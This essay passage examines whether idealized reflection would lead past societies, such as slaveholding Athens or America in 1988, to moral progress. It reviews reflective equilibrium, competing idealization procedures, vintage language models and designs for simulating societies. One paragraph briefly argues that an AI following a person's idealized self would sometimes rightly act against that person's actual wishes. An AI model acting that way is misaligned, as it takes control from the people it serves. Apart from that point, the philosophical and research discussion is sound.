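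Yudkowsky also wants the reflectors to be more like the people they wish they were. The citizen wishes to be just, brave and generous, but he also admires men with leisure. Aristotle remarked that owners who could afford a steward left their slaves to him while they pursued politics or philosophy. If the citizen became more like his ideal, he might only become a gentler master who frees the weaver in his will, as Aristotle freed some of his own slaves.

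Pity offers a better route to rejecting slavery. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defined it as pain at an undeserved harm that might also happen to oneself or one's friends. The weaver's fate clearly fits this definition. If the citizen already thinks she did nothing to deserve it, he needs only the further premise that nobody should profit by keeping another person in an undeserved misfortune. He probably accepts this in other cases, since he would despise a man who found a shipwrecked neighbour and sold him. So it is reasonable to expect that many idealized Athenians would free the weaver. But the citizen can still reply that the law of war covers her and not the neighbour, and he can maintain this without denying any fact or contradicting himself.

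### Must fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith would expect the citizen to give up the law of war eventually. In *The Moral Problem*, he holds that to say someone has reason to do something is to say that all fully rational people would want it done in that person's situation. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and have made their desires as coherent and unified as possible. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith thought mind-independent moral facts were the best explanation of past agreement.

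Smith's definition has a severe consequence if he is wrong about convergence. Suppose a fully rational Athenian would keep the weaver enslaved and a fully rational modern person would free her. Then neither would have a reason of the kind Smith describes, though this would not make slavery right in Athens. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls a disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, knew the nonmoral facts and were willing to change their views. Nobody has observed such people, so both sides are predicting whether they would agree.

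Sharon Street thinks that fully rational people could disagree in this way. Her best-known example, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and values torturing people for its own sake. Because torture is itself one of his aims, nobody can show him that it is a poor way to get what he wants. Street accepts that, on her view, he has good reason to torture. She adds that he would be very unlike any actual human being, that his reasons are not reasons for anyone else, and that other people may condemn him and stop him.

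Christine Korsgaard would answer that even this Caligula is mistaken. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value his own capacity to choose, since otherwise his choices would give him no reason to do anything. Other people have the same capacity, so he must value it in them too. The last step is the weakest, because Caligula can say that he values his capacity only because it is his.

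The Caligula example shows at most that coherence does not guarantee a decent result. It does not show how often coherence would fail to produce one in real people. The Athenian cares less about the weaver's freedom than about his own comfort, which is a much more common attitude than Caligula's. But unlike Caligula, he feels ordinary pity and does not want her to suffer, and reflection can start from that pity.

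### Starting from a monstrous judgement

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar problem for reflective equilibrium in 2010. They imagined a calm, well-informed person who sincerely judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then, and who applies the method correctly. If he still holds the judgement afterwards, that hardly makes it reasonable. Kelly and McGrath concluded that good moral reasoning must involve more than the method, because so much depends on whether the starting judgements were reasonable.

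A defender can reply that nobody holds such a judgement in isolation. The man presumably also thinks that murder is wrong when other people do it, and the more beliefs of this kind he has, the harder it will be to keep his odd conviction. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* would let him start from more judgements, because it drops Rawls's requirement that a considered judgement be confident. An Athenian who was faintly uneasy about the weaver could therefore include his unease. The paper accepts that people often still have contradictory judgements after screening out bad information, faulty deductions and personal interest, and that they must then revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more permissive view, found in David Lewis, which allows all of a person's opinions. This would admit the citizen's unease along with his prejudices about Thracians.

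Kelly and McGrath also thought that Rawls's restrictions exclude too much. If people must set aside any judgement they stand to gain from, a victim of racial discrimination cannot start from the judgement that it is wrong. T. R. Edward answers that the victim can start from cases in which he has less at stake, such as a university that dismisses a man for having a tattoo, although it does not affect his ability to do his job. A general principle that explains why this is wrong will also rule out discrimination over skin colour. Similarly, the weaver could start from the case of the shipwrecked neighbour.

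The restriction excludes more of the citizen's judgements than the weaver's, because he profits from the judgement that he may own her. Most Athenians with any influence on public opinion profited from similar judgements. An AI that applied it strictly would discard nearly everything slaveholders believed about slavery and make them work it out again from other cases. This may be reflective equilibrium's best chance of recovering abolition, although the citizen might still derive the law of war from his views on captured horses and armour.

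### Reflectors who drift apart

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that more reflection would lead people to agree. They think people may agree as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. In *Better Futures*, a collection that includes their essay, MacAskill (2025) models each person's reflection as a random walk on a plane.

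Suppose that two Athenians start with identical views, and that each argument moves each man one unit in a random direction, independently of the other. Because some steps cancel out, each man's typical distance from where he began (the square root of the average squared distance) is √*n* units after *n* arguments. The typical gap between the two men is √2 times larger because it combines two independent walks. After 100 arguments, each man is about 10 units from his starting point and 14 from the other man. After 10,000, the distances are about 100 and 141. The typical gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

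This changes if something pulls both men towards the same view. If each man also moves 10% of the way towards the same fixed point before each random step, the typical gap levels off at about 3.2 units, however long they reflect. Even a 1% pull keeps the gap to about 10 units. Forethought's essay suggests two possible sources of such a pull. The arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or good experiences might lead whoever has them to believe that those experiences are good. The second would not obviously help slaves, since Pasion knew what slavery felt like and still imposed it on others.

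Reflectors who argue with each other would also keep their views closer together, because each one's steps would depend on the others'. But they could all drift in the same direction, so Yudkowsky's condition that people had "grown up farther together" might produce agreement without improvement. The fixed point, where further reflection no longer changes their views, could also be an error that draws reflectors in.

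The model measures the distance between two people's entire moral views, whereas abolition concerns a single issue. Moorhouse and MacAskill need very precise agreement because they ask whether people would bring about something close to the best possible future. Two utilitarians might never agree about which experiences are most valuable but still agree that the weaver should be freed. The random walk is therefore a stronger objection to expecting one final human morality than to expecting reflectors to reject slavery. It still counts heavily against relying on time alone, since without a pull the citizen is as likely to move away from abolition as towards it.

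### Competing procedures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been attracted to a theory of value like Lewis's, but he now doubts that it gives a single authoritative answer, because there are many ways to idealize someone. If the idealization procedure determines the moral truth, nobody can choose a procedure by checking which one finds the truth.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, while those who have read it think it opened their eyes. Athens had a real dispute of this kind over tragedy, which Plato wanted to keep out of his ideal city partly because it encourages people to indulge in pity at the expense of reason. Someone who agreed with Plato would design a reflection procedure that kept the citizen away from *The Trojan Women*, while an admirer of Euripides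 would make him watch it, so the weaver's freedom might depend on who designed the procedure.

The designers could choose a procedure without consulting the citizen, but even the obvious choice, giving him full information, does not determine how much weight he should give to pity and how much to the law of war. They could let him choose, but he might defer to the oracle at Delphi. Or they could ask what he would choose if he were already idealized, which Carlsmith compares to telling a group to pick the best voting procedure by using the best voting procedure. His approval afterwards would not show that the procedure was a good one, because a procedure that turned him into an enthusiastic slave dealer would probably also leave him grateful for it.

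A procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. *To first order, moral realism and moral anti-realism are the same thing* describes moral improvement as a random walk that continues until a person's views meet certain criteria, such as consistency and simplicity. Nobody can predict how far the person's views will have drifted by then. The citizen may keep the law of war if he stops as soon as his views are consistent. If they must also be simple, he may replace it with the principle that nobody can own anybody, but "the strong may own the weak" is just as simple.

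Even if his idealized self rejected slavery, the citizen might not take its advice. MacAskill suspects that many people would find their idealized selves undesirably alien, and compares the difficulty of persuading them to that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An AI that followed the idealized self would then act against the actual citizen's wishes. Sometimes it should, but the case for overriding him is weak if a slightly different idealization procedure would have given the opposite advice.

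Carlsmith allows that different reflection procedures might still lead to many of the same conclusions. If nearly all the plausible ones led to the conclusion that the weaver should be freed, their differing conclusions about tragedy would matter much less.

### Grading the procedures

Like the voter of 1750, the Athenian can serve as a test of a reflection procedure. A procedure that leaves him content to own slaves fails. A pass is harder to interpret, because the people judging the result use their own values to decide which answer is correct.

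An Athenian examiner could test procedures for idealized reflection on Homer's heroes, who saw little shame in piracy, and keep those that led the heroes to the opinions of a respectable Athenian. If a procedure also led them to reject slavery, he would count it as a failure. Modern examiners who work this way will also select procedures that lead to what they already believe, even though they wanted idealized reflection to help them find their mistakes.

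The circularity is not always a problem. Someone who makes thermometers can check them in melting ice and boiling water, then rely on them at temperatures in between, because he has reason to think that mercury expands fairly evenly over the whole range. People can have excellent grounds for thinking slavery wrong without a similar reason to think that a procedure that is right about slavery will also be right about farm animals or digital minds.

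Designers can also easily adjust a procedure until it passes, by adding compassion, Euripides, or a rule against self-interested judgements. Suppose they have four such choices with two options each, which makes 16 possible procedures, and that even a worthless procedure has a 30% chance of rejecting slavery. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one procedure passes when tested on Athens is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or more than 99%. The designers may therefore have supplied the answer themselves, like a caller who uses Yudkowsky's chronophone to pass on arguments for what he already believes.

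Testing on several societies would help, as long as the designers settled the details of every procedure beforehand. A worthless procedure would have a 0.3⁵ chance, or about 0.2%, of passing in five unrelated societies, and the chance that any of the 16 passed would be about 4%. Real societies are less independent than this assumes, and testing five slaveholding ones would be close to running the same test five times. A better selection might include Britain in 1750, China when parents bound their daughters' feet, and the Aztec empire, where priests sacrificed captives.

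The tests should also cover changes that people now regret. A procedure starting from American opinion in 1890 should not endorse compulsory sterilisation, and one starting from Virginian opinion in 1800 should not arrive at Calhoun's view that slavery was a positive good. Otherwise a procedure could do well on the tests by overturning whatever people believed. A procedure should also leave some old opinions alone, such as the Athenian belief that people should look after their elderly parents.

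Another safeguard is to remove the ingredients of the idealization one at a time. If the citizen frees the weaver only when compassion is included, the designers need a reason for including it that he could accept. They may have one, because he already pities people who suffer undeserved misfortunes. If their only reason is that modern people value compassion, they have built a modern value into the procedure.

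Modern scholars who predict what a citizen of a slaveholding society would conclude after ideal reflection may be biased, because they want him to reject slavery. Language models trained only on old texts might make less biased predictions, if they can reason well enough to do so.

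## Can language models trained only on old texts test the answer?

A vintage language model is one trained only on texts written before a chosen date. Researchers could train such a model on texts written up to 1750, have it examine its moral views at length, and see whether it came to condemn the slave trade. They could run this reflection thousands of times instead of having to imagine it themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test of whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

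Asking a modern model to play a voter of 1750 would be cheaper than training one only on old texts, but the modern model has read how the debate over slavery ended. If it condemned the slave trade, nobody could tell whether it had reasoned its way to that answer or remembered it. It may also imitate the period poorly. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Further training on old texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

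The psychologist Adam Mastroianni would not expect much from a vintage model either. He says in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* that if you asked an AI built in ancient Greece how to land on the moon, it would reply that the moon is a god. That is probably what it would say at first, but the test is about what it would say after looking for contradictions in its views and considering objections to them.

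### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to study moral change with historical models. They worried that AI systems trained on present opinion would entrench present errors, and wanted systems that could anticipate moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and made two models for each century, 18 in all.

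They represent a model's values as a list of 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions. Some of the numbers measure how likely the model is to put one moral rule above others in a dilemma, and the rest measure its general outlook on the world. To compare two models, they treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

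Suppose the list had only two numbers, for obedience to authority and for avoiding harm. One century scores (0.8, 0.4) and a later one (0.4, 0.8). The cosine is (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8² + 0.4²), or 0.8. Two societies with opposite priorities can therefore look fairly similar on this measure, so a small difference in the cosine may correspond to a large difference in values.

ProgressGym sets an AI three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time. In the first, the AI has to follow the values of the current century. In the second, it has to predict the values of later centuries, and it scores higher the closer it gets. In the third, the AI and a model that stands in for humanity influence each other. The model is retrained on the AI's output, and the score depends on how close the model comes to the values of later centuries.

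Qiu and colleagues tested a simple method that retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. They compared it with methods that project the trend in preferences one or two centuries ahead and train the AI on the projection. The table shows results for direct preference optimisation, a common training technique. Higher scores are better, but the columns use different scales.

| Method | Following | Predicting | Influence in both directions |
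|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with the current century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Project one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Project two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The method that scored highest on prediction made no predictions during training. With another technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, though, the best version that projected two centuries ahead scored 29.5 on prediction, compared with 23.3 for the best version that only kept up with changes as they happened. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and draw only hypotheses from them.

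ProgressGym cannot show whether reflection would recover abolition. Its models all began as Llama 3, a modern model, and were then trained on old texts, so even the thirteenth-century model had already been trained on text about the end of slavery. Qiu and colleagues also found that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The prediction score counts whatever came later as progress, so an AI at the eighteenth-century step would score points for predicting nineteenth-century race science as well as abolition.

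### Where opinion will go and where it should go

Predicting a change in opinion is different from finding reasons for it. An American who predicted in 1925 that more states would sterilise people against their will would have been right, but that would not have given anyone a reason to support sterilisation.

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) studies forecasting directly. Ghenis gave language models past results for questions from the General Social Survey, told them to answer as a social scientist of a given year, and asked them to predict the result of a later survey as a single number. In the cleanest test, GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, was asked to predict the share of Americans in 2024 who would say that same-sex relations were not wrong at all. That share had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69%, but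 the actual share was 55%.

Some of the fall may be due to the survey's move from interviews to the web. Still, the model seems to have extended the trend in a straight line. Across 16 questions, language models' predictions were off by an average of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for predicting no change. However, the answers may have been in some models' training data.

Ghenis's larger goal is to forecast what people would value if they were prosperous and well informed and had time to deliberate, which is close to extrapolated volition. No survey can check such a forecast, because nobody has lived under those conditions. He denies that a forecast has any moral authority and sees it as one source of information for democratic debate.

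### Models that have read only old texts

To avoid ProgressGym's first problem, developers have to train a model from scratch on old text. *History LLMs*, by the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes historians' growing interest in this. In 2025 their group introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

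In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest well-documented vintage model (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and trained a "modern twin" with the same design on text from the web. In June, *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presented TypewriterLM, a model about half talkie's size from researchers at Waterloo, Oxford and elsewhere. It was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

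None of these models is suitable for testing the voter of 1750, because too little text survives from before his time. A common rule of thumb, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) applies to old Polish texts, is that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By this rule, talkie has just enough text for its size. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century, so a model trained only on text up to 1750 would have to be far smaller. Foot-binding may be easier to test than the slave trade, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose cutoff falls decades before Kang Youwei's campaign.

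A vintage model is useful here only if it represents the views of its period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a point of view. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would describe Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The historian credited Indians themselves, while a colonial report of 1882 had credited Macaulay.

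Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first compared the probability each model assigned to the authentic answer with those it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones, and talkie did best. On questions that called for a passage from a particular viewpoint, it ranked the authentic answer first 25% of the time, compared with 14% for its modern twin. The second method scored passages the models wrote themselves. On this, talkie scored 33 out of 100 and the best modern model, GPT-5.6, scored 72, while authentic passages average 90. Even the best modern models tended towards caricature, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women.

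This result makes reflection harder to test. Talkie learned the period's habits of thought but expresses them badly, while the models that argue well were trained on text that covers what happened next. Talkie also has no single set of starting values. Its training text includes writing by bishops, socialists, judges and suffragists, and its answer to a moral question may depend on whose writing the question's wording most resembles.

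### The nearest experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a vintage model reflects on its moral views and then answers again. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had the vintage model talkie complete sentences about 12 contested subjects, such as the death penalty, abortion and married women's paid work. Talkie's completion about marriage between people of different races called it "unsuccessful", on the grounds that differences of race were hostile to harmony. Talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 subjects.

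Yakura and colleagues checked whether these were views of the period by comparing talkie's answers with the oldest Gallup polls they could find on eight of the subjects. The answers matched the majority view on five. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after 1930.

Yakura and colleagues studied moral reflection in people rather than in the model. They asked 240 British and American adults to predict the answers of either talkie or GPT-5.5, and to chat with it. Those who used talkie came to think less of the morals of a century ago, but were no more likely than those who used GPT-5.5 to say they had reconsidered their own values. Some noticed that talkie endorsed equality in general but denied it to particular groups, and they challenged it on this. A search for reflective equilibrium would start from such a conflict, but the experiment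 did not measure whether talkie ever changed its position.

Preparing the questions also showed that talkie is far from being able to reflect. When a sentence ended with "because", talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason. When the researchers told it to avoid circular reasoning, it included words from the instruction in its answers, but its reasoning was still circular.

### Designing a reflection test

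A proper test would begin with a cutoff and a list of later changes, fixed before anyone ran the model. As with the tests on the Athenian, researchers would also need decoys, meaning changes that people later regretted, and some old opinions that ought to survive. Here are some possible targets and decoys:

| Cutoff | Target changes | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 | Ending slavery in the British Empire and the United States | Calhoun's view that slavery is a positive good |
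| 1900 | Votes for women in Britain and the United States | Compulsory sterilisation |
| 1930 | Acceptance of interracial marriage and of homosexuality | Lobotomy; interning Japanese Americans |

Choosing the targets and decoys by present values brings in the circularity that affects any test of this kind.

The researchers would then describe each practice in neutral words that a reader of the period could understand, and record the model's verdicts. Yakura and colleagues drew 25 answers to each question. If a model's answers are evenly split, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 25 answers, which is too large to detect a modest change, and 2.5 points with 400.

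To reflect, the model could state the principles behind its verdicts, apply them to other cases, write the best argument it can on each side and try to resolve any contradictions. Then it would answer the original questions again. It should read only texts from before the cutoff and its own writing, and the researchers should vary the order of the arguments. A second version of the test could add later facts but no later moral opinions. Comparing the two versions would help separate the effects of Yudkowsky's condition that people "knew more" from those of his condition that they "thought faster".

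*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses a more mechanical procedure. An algorithm marks a few moral claims true or false at random, then adds and changes marks until the model can easily predict each one from the others and none of them contradict. On everyday moral judgements, this raised one small model's agreement with human answers from 67% to 96%. On claims about the human rights of different groups, it lowered the average error rate across four models from 12% to 4%.

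The researchers used modern models and graded them by modern answers. Talkie's most coherent set of judgements might be a racial hierarchy, and rewarding a model for good arguments has been found to make it more consistent without making it more accurate. But the algorithm would be easy to try on talkie because it needs no outside opinions.

A model's answers may change after reflection simply because it has written several pages of text. In the control run without reflection, the model should therefore write just as much about something irrelevant, such as beekeeping, before answering again.

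Researchers should look for a larger shift towards the targets than towards the decoys. Suppose a model approves of 20% of each at first. If reflection raises its approval of the targets to 50% and of the decoys to 45%, the difference is only 5 points, and reflection has mostly made the model readier to approve of anything new. If its approval of the decoys instead stays at 20%, the difference is 30 points, and reflection has distinguished the changes people now endorse from the ones they regret.

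### What could spoil the result

Modern text gets into old collections through editors' introductions, footnotes and wrong dates. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library catalogue that dated every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began.

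Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. Talkie showed some knowledge of only 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, but under the same lenient marking it recognised only 53% of the events before its cutoff. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence against leakage than it seems. Luo and colleagues also warn that leaked social values are harder to find than leaked facts. A model might absorb a modern attitude to race from a few hundred modern prefaces without learning any dates.

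Researchers could estimate the danger of a leak by training copies of a model with small, known amounts of modern writing added to the old texts. If a tiny amount noticeably changed the moral verdicts, an undetected leak could explain a success.

Training a model to hold a conversation also exposes it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias for the first stage of this training, but then had Claude, a modern model, judge talkie's answers. An earlier version spoke in lists after this training. If Claude also preferred kinder or more egalitarian answers, talkie would have learned some modern morality too. Luo and colleagues built their training answers from words in the old documents, though modern models still helped to write the questions and choose the examples. A reflection test should therefore use a model from before conversational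 training where possible, and have the vintage model judge its own arguments.

The written record is also a poor sample of what people thought. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. Parliamentary and legal papers make up 37% of them, and masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Enslaved people wrote very little of what libraries kept. If such a model failed to reject slavery, the reason might be that it started from the opinions of lawyers and members of Parliament, and Anderson would expect it to fail from that starting point. Researchers could give more weight to the autobiographies of former slaves, but they would then be choosing the starting society themselves.

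Old texts often contain the winning arguments too. The training data of any model with a cutoff of 1830 probably includes Clarkson and Wesley, and that of a model with a cutoff of 1930 may include Edward Carpenter's defence of love between men. If the model's position changed, it might only be repeating them. The test would still have some value, since a real reflector could have read those books too and would still have had to tell the good arguments from the bad. But it would not show that reflection could have found the arguments in the first place. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model without the relevant books. Yakura and colleagues suggest something similar for events, in which two copies of a 1930 model are trained on texts up to 1950, one of them with the Second World War removed from its texts. They concede that there would be no historical record to check this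 second copy against.

Vintage models reason badly, which is the most serious obstacle at present. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, talkie does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with an eighth as many parameters. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, TypewriterLM gets 28% right, where guessing would get about 25%. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an older study by the AI company Anthropic, found that models could correct biased answers on request only once they had about 22 billion parameters. Better training has probably lowered that threshold, but talkie is well below it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

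If talkie's answers still condemned interracial marriage after lengthy reflection, this would therefore be very weak evidence about the people of 1930. To gauge how weak, researchers could first test whether the model identifies an easier contradiction, in an invented society with a custom that plainly violates its stated principles. If the model misses this contradiction, it is unlikely to find the ones in its own period's views.

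## Should an AI extrapolating human values simulate shared experience or only better reasoning?

Even a vintage model that reasoned very well would be reflecting alone, with only old books to consult. Yudkowsky did not want an AI to extrapolate people this way. His condition that they "had grown up farther together" rules out asking what someone would want if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. One reason is that people influence one another all their lives, so extrapolating someone alone would produce a person he was never going to become. Yudkowsky also thought that some social influences make people nicer, and he wanted the extrapolation to include those.

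He did not want to include every influence, because people might decide that some were not worth extrapolating. His example was a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Excluding some influences sounds sensible, but choosing which ones is partly a moral question.

Suppose an AI had extrapolated the volition of Americans in 1988, when about 12% supported same-sex marriage. Many opponents considered gay activists a corrupting influence and their own church a good one. Many Americans today would say the opposite. Either group could largely determine the result by choosing which influences to simulate.

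### Who chooses the influences?

Yudkowsky considered the shortcut of extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He rejected it because whoever proposes it has already judged compassion good and hatred bad. He preferred to extrapolate people's own ability to make such judgements, as part of their wish to be better people.

On this approach people's wishes decide which influences count, but it matters when the AI asks them. Yudkowsky thought one could avoid the circularity of asking what people would choose if they were wiser by first asking how they would define wisdom if they knew more, then using that definition in another round. Similarly, the AI could ask better-informed Americans which social influences to include before simulating any. But those Americans would be reflecting alone, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

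He accepted that the programmers' starting choices could greatly affect the result. If their first attempt went badly, he would allow them about three tries, but he warned against running through sixteen. Even three is generous, because each extra try gives a worthless procedure another chance to produce the answer the programmers want.

Carlsmith compares these programmers to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a few people with the power to decide the values of every later generation. Lewis thought they would be tyrants unless they answered to an objective morality. Carlsmith points out that even a worldwide democratic process would involve far fewer people than would later live with its results. A more inclusive procedure therefore reduces the problem without removing it.

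### Four designs

The AI's designers could have extrapolated the values of Americans in 1988 in at least four ways. They could have modelled each person as a lone ideal reasoner with more facts, more time and less bias, or modelled a group of people deliberating. They could have simulated a whole society for decades, including its friendships, protests and elections. Or they could have made the AI wait while real people slowly made up their minds. The table shows which causes of the real change each design would keep.

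| Cause of the change in opinion | Lone reasoner | Deliberating group | Simulated society | Real, slow reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting to know gay people | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Protest and political pressure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Politicians and court rulings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Older opponents dying | No | No | Possibly | Yes |

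Generational replacement produced a good part of the rise in support, but it is hard to handle in a simulated society. If simulated opponents die and younger supporters replace them, the result shows what the successors of the Americans of 1988 would want rather than what those Americans would want on reflection. A simulation in which nobody dies leaves out an important part of what happened.

### Thinking alone

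Simulating one person reasoning alone takes the least computation and requires nobody to suffer. It would correct an opponent of gay rights who believed that gay men were incapable of lasting relationships. But it might not give him all the relevant knowledge, because some knowledge seems to come only from experience.

The philosopher David Sobel raised a problem in 1994 for theories that define a person's good by what he would want if he were fully informed. To compare two ways of life, someone would have to know what each is like for the person living it, but living one can change what the other is like. Someone who has sampled many other lives cannot find out what it is like to be Amish and to have known nothing else. An AI could wipe his memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. He would then vividly remember caring about incompatible things, and would still need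 a standpoint from which to weigh them.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people also need particular character traits to appreciate particular facts. A cautious person and a reckless one will notice different things about the same life, and nobody can be both at once. So there may be no possible person who appreciates everything. Even if there were one, she might be so unlike the original person that he would have no reason to take her advice.

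*Transformative Experience* (2014), by L. A. Paul, discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman deciding whether to become a mother cannot work out beforehand how much she will value it, because motherhood may change the standards she judges it by. Something similar might happen to a man who opposes same-sex marriage and then learns that his son is gay. He might come to see the change in his values as the most important thing he ever learned, even if he would have called it a corruption beforehand. An AI that simulated the experience would have to decide whether to trust the father's judgment from before the experience or after it.

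These are serious objections to defining a person's good by full information, but they are weaker against using reflection to answer a single question. The father does not have to know what every life is like, or rank gay lives against straight ones, to see that a law harms people who have done nothing wrong. He can learn a lot about that harm from what they tell him. The lone reasoner does badly mainly with people who would fully understand the harm and not care.

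### Deliberating together

A deliberating group adds other people's testimony and criticism, so it can supply some of what excluded people contribute to a moral debate, depending on who takes part. Suppose 3% of the participants would say openly that they were gay, and the AI divided everyone at random into groups of 13, about the size used in the Dallas deliberative poll. Only about a third of the groups would include such a person.

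The designers could reserve places for gay people in every group, but in 1988 they might not have thought to do so. A general rule that everyone affected by a decision must be represented would have helped, without assuming that same-sex marriage is right. But the rule works only if the designers know who counts as affected, and the British government of 1750 might have left out the slaves.

The group could also grow worse together. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of humanity might become kinder under extrapolation. The other 80% might then vote to disenfranchise the kinder minority, or to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He admitted that CEV did not rule this out. Adding a list of rights would prevent it, but he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten.

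### Simulating a society

A simulated society would include the pressures that a discussion leaves out. The AI could also run the simulation many times and see how often the same moral change occurred. If it occurred in nearly every run, the real change would look much less like luck.

But the AI might have to reproduce terrible events. The AIDS epidemic was one of the reasons so many gay Americans came out, and it had killed more than 300,000 people in the United States by the end of 1995. If the simulated people could suffer, the AI would be giving them a fatal disease to find out whether their neighbours would come to respect them. If 3% of the 245 million Americans of 1988 were gay, a thousand runs of the simulation would create more than 7 billion people who had to live with exclusion, nearly as many as are alive today.

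Someone could defend such a simulation by comparing it to a medical trial, in which a few people bear a risk so that many others benefit. But simulated people, unlike trial participants, could not consent beforehand because they did not yet exist. A trial is also hard to justify when safer evidence is available, and gay people in 1988 could have told the AI how exclusion affected them.

Yudkowsky answered that the simulations must not be people. He noted that he can imagine roughly how someone would behave without creating a new person in his head. The AI might similarly predict only broad facts, such as a 99% chance that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposal. But he worried that banning sentient simulations could bias the results, especially on what counts as a sentient simulation.

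Whether a rough model would be good enough depends on how contact changes minds. If it mostly gives people evidence, the AI only has to predict how their beliefs would respond to that evidence. If it works more like the experiences Paul describes, an accurate prediction may require reproducing what the person feels, and the AI may have created someone who feels it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks solving the problem of AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. He lists AI welfare among several risks and thinks people probably can't deal with at least one of them without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

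### Propaganda, conquest and status

A realistic simulation would also contain bad influences. Dai thinks morality is largely a status game. In 2021 he argued that moral philosophers are unusual in suspecting that they are confused about morality and trying to reason their way out. He drew on the writer Will Storr, who holds that most people display virtue to gain status in their group, and that each group rewards different displays. If this is right, a simulated society might adopt whichever views earned its members the most status, and after fifty more years together it might be more confident but no kinder. Dai adds that people seldom discuss this because they would lose status by admitting that they hold a moral view to gain it.

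The designers should not simply remove status seeking. A simulation of Britain without personal ambition, national pride or its coercion of other countries would have left out part of what ended slavery. Competition for status can also help reflection when a group rewards the right things. Philosophers, for example, can often gain status by finding a mistake in an argument.

The designers might instead count a change of mind only if the person would keep it after learning what had caused it. A man who had become more accepting of gay people would probably keep his new view after learning that it came from liking a gay colleague, but he might give it up if he learned that it came from faked news reports. This rule would exclude changes caused by lies fairly well. It would be much less effective at excluding changes caused by status, because people whose friends have approved of them for a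 belief over many years will usually have found other reasons for holding it.

### Waiting for real people

The remaining design avoids simulation. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that when William MacAskill introduced the idea of a "long reflection" in 2018, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges's impression is that some researchers now take seriously a period of weeks or months, because AI could do so much of the thinking. He believes this confuses learning, in which people come to hold more accurate beliefs, with what he calls becoming, in which they change what they value. In his view, AI can greatly speed up learning but not becoming, which takes as long as human lives require.

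If Torges is right, a reflection lasting only a few months would be more like the lone reasoner than like history. It could correct false beliefs about gay people, but few fathers would find out in those months that they had a gay son.

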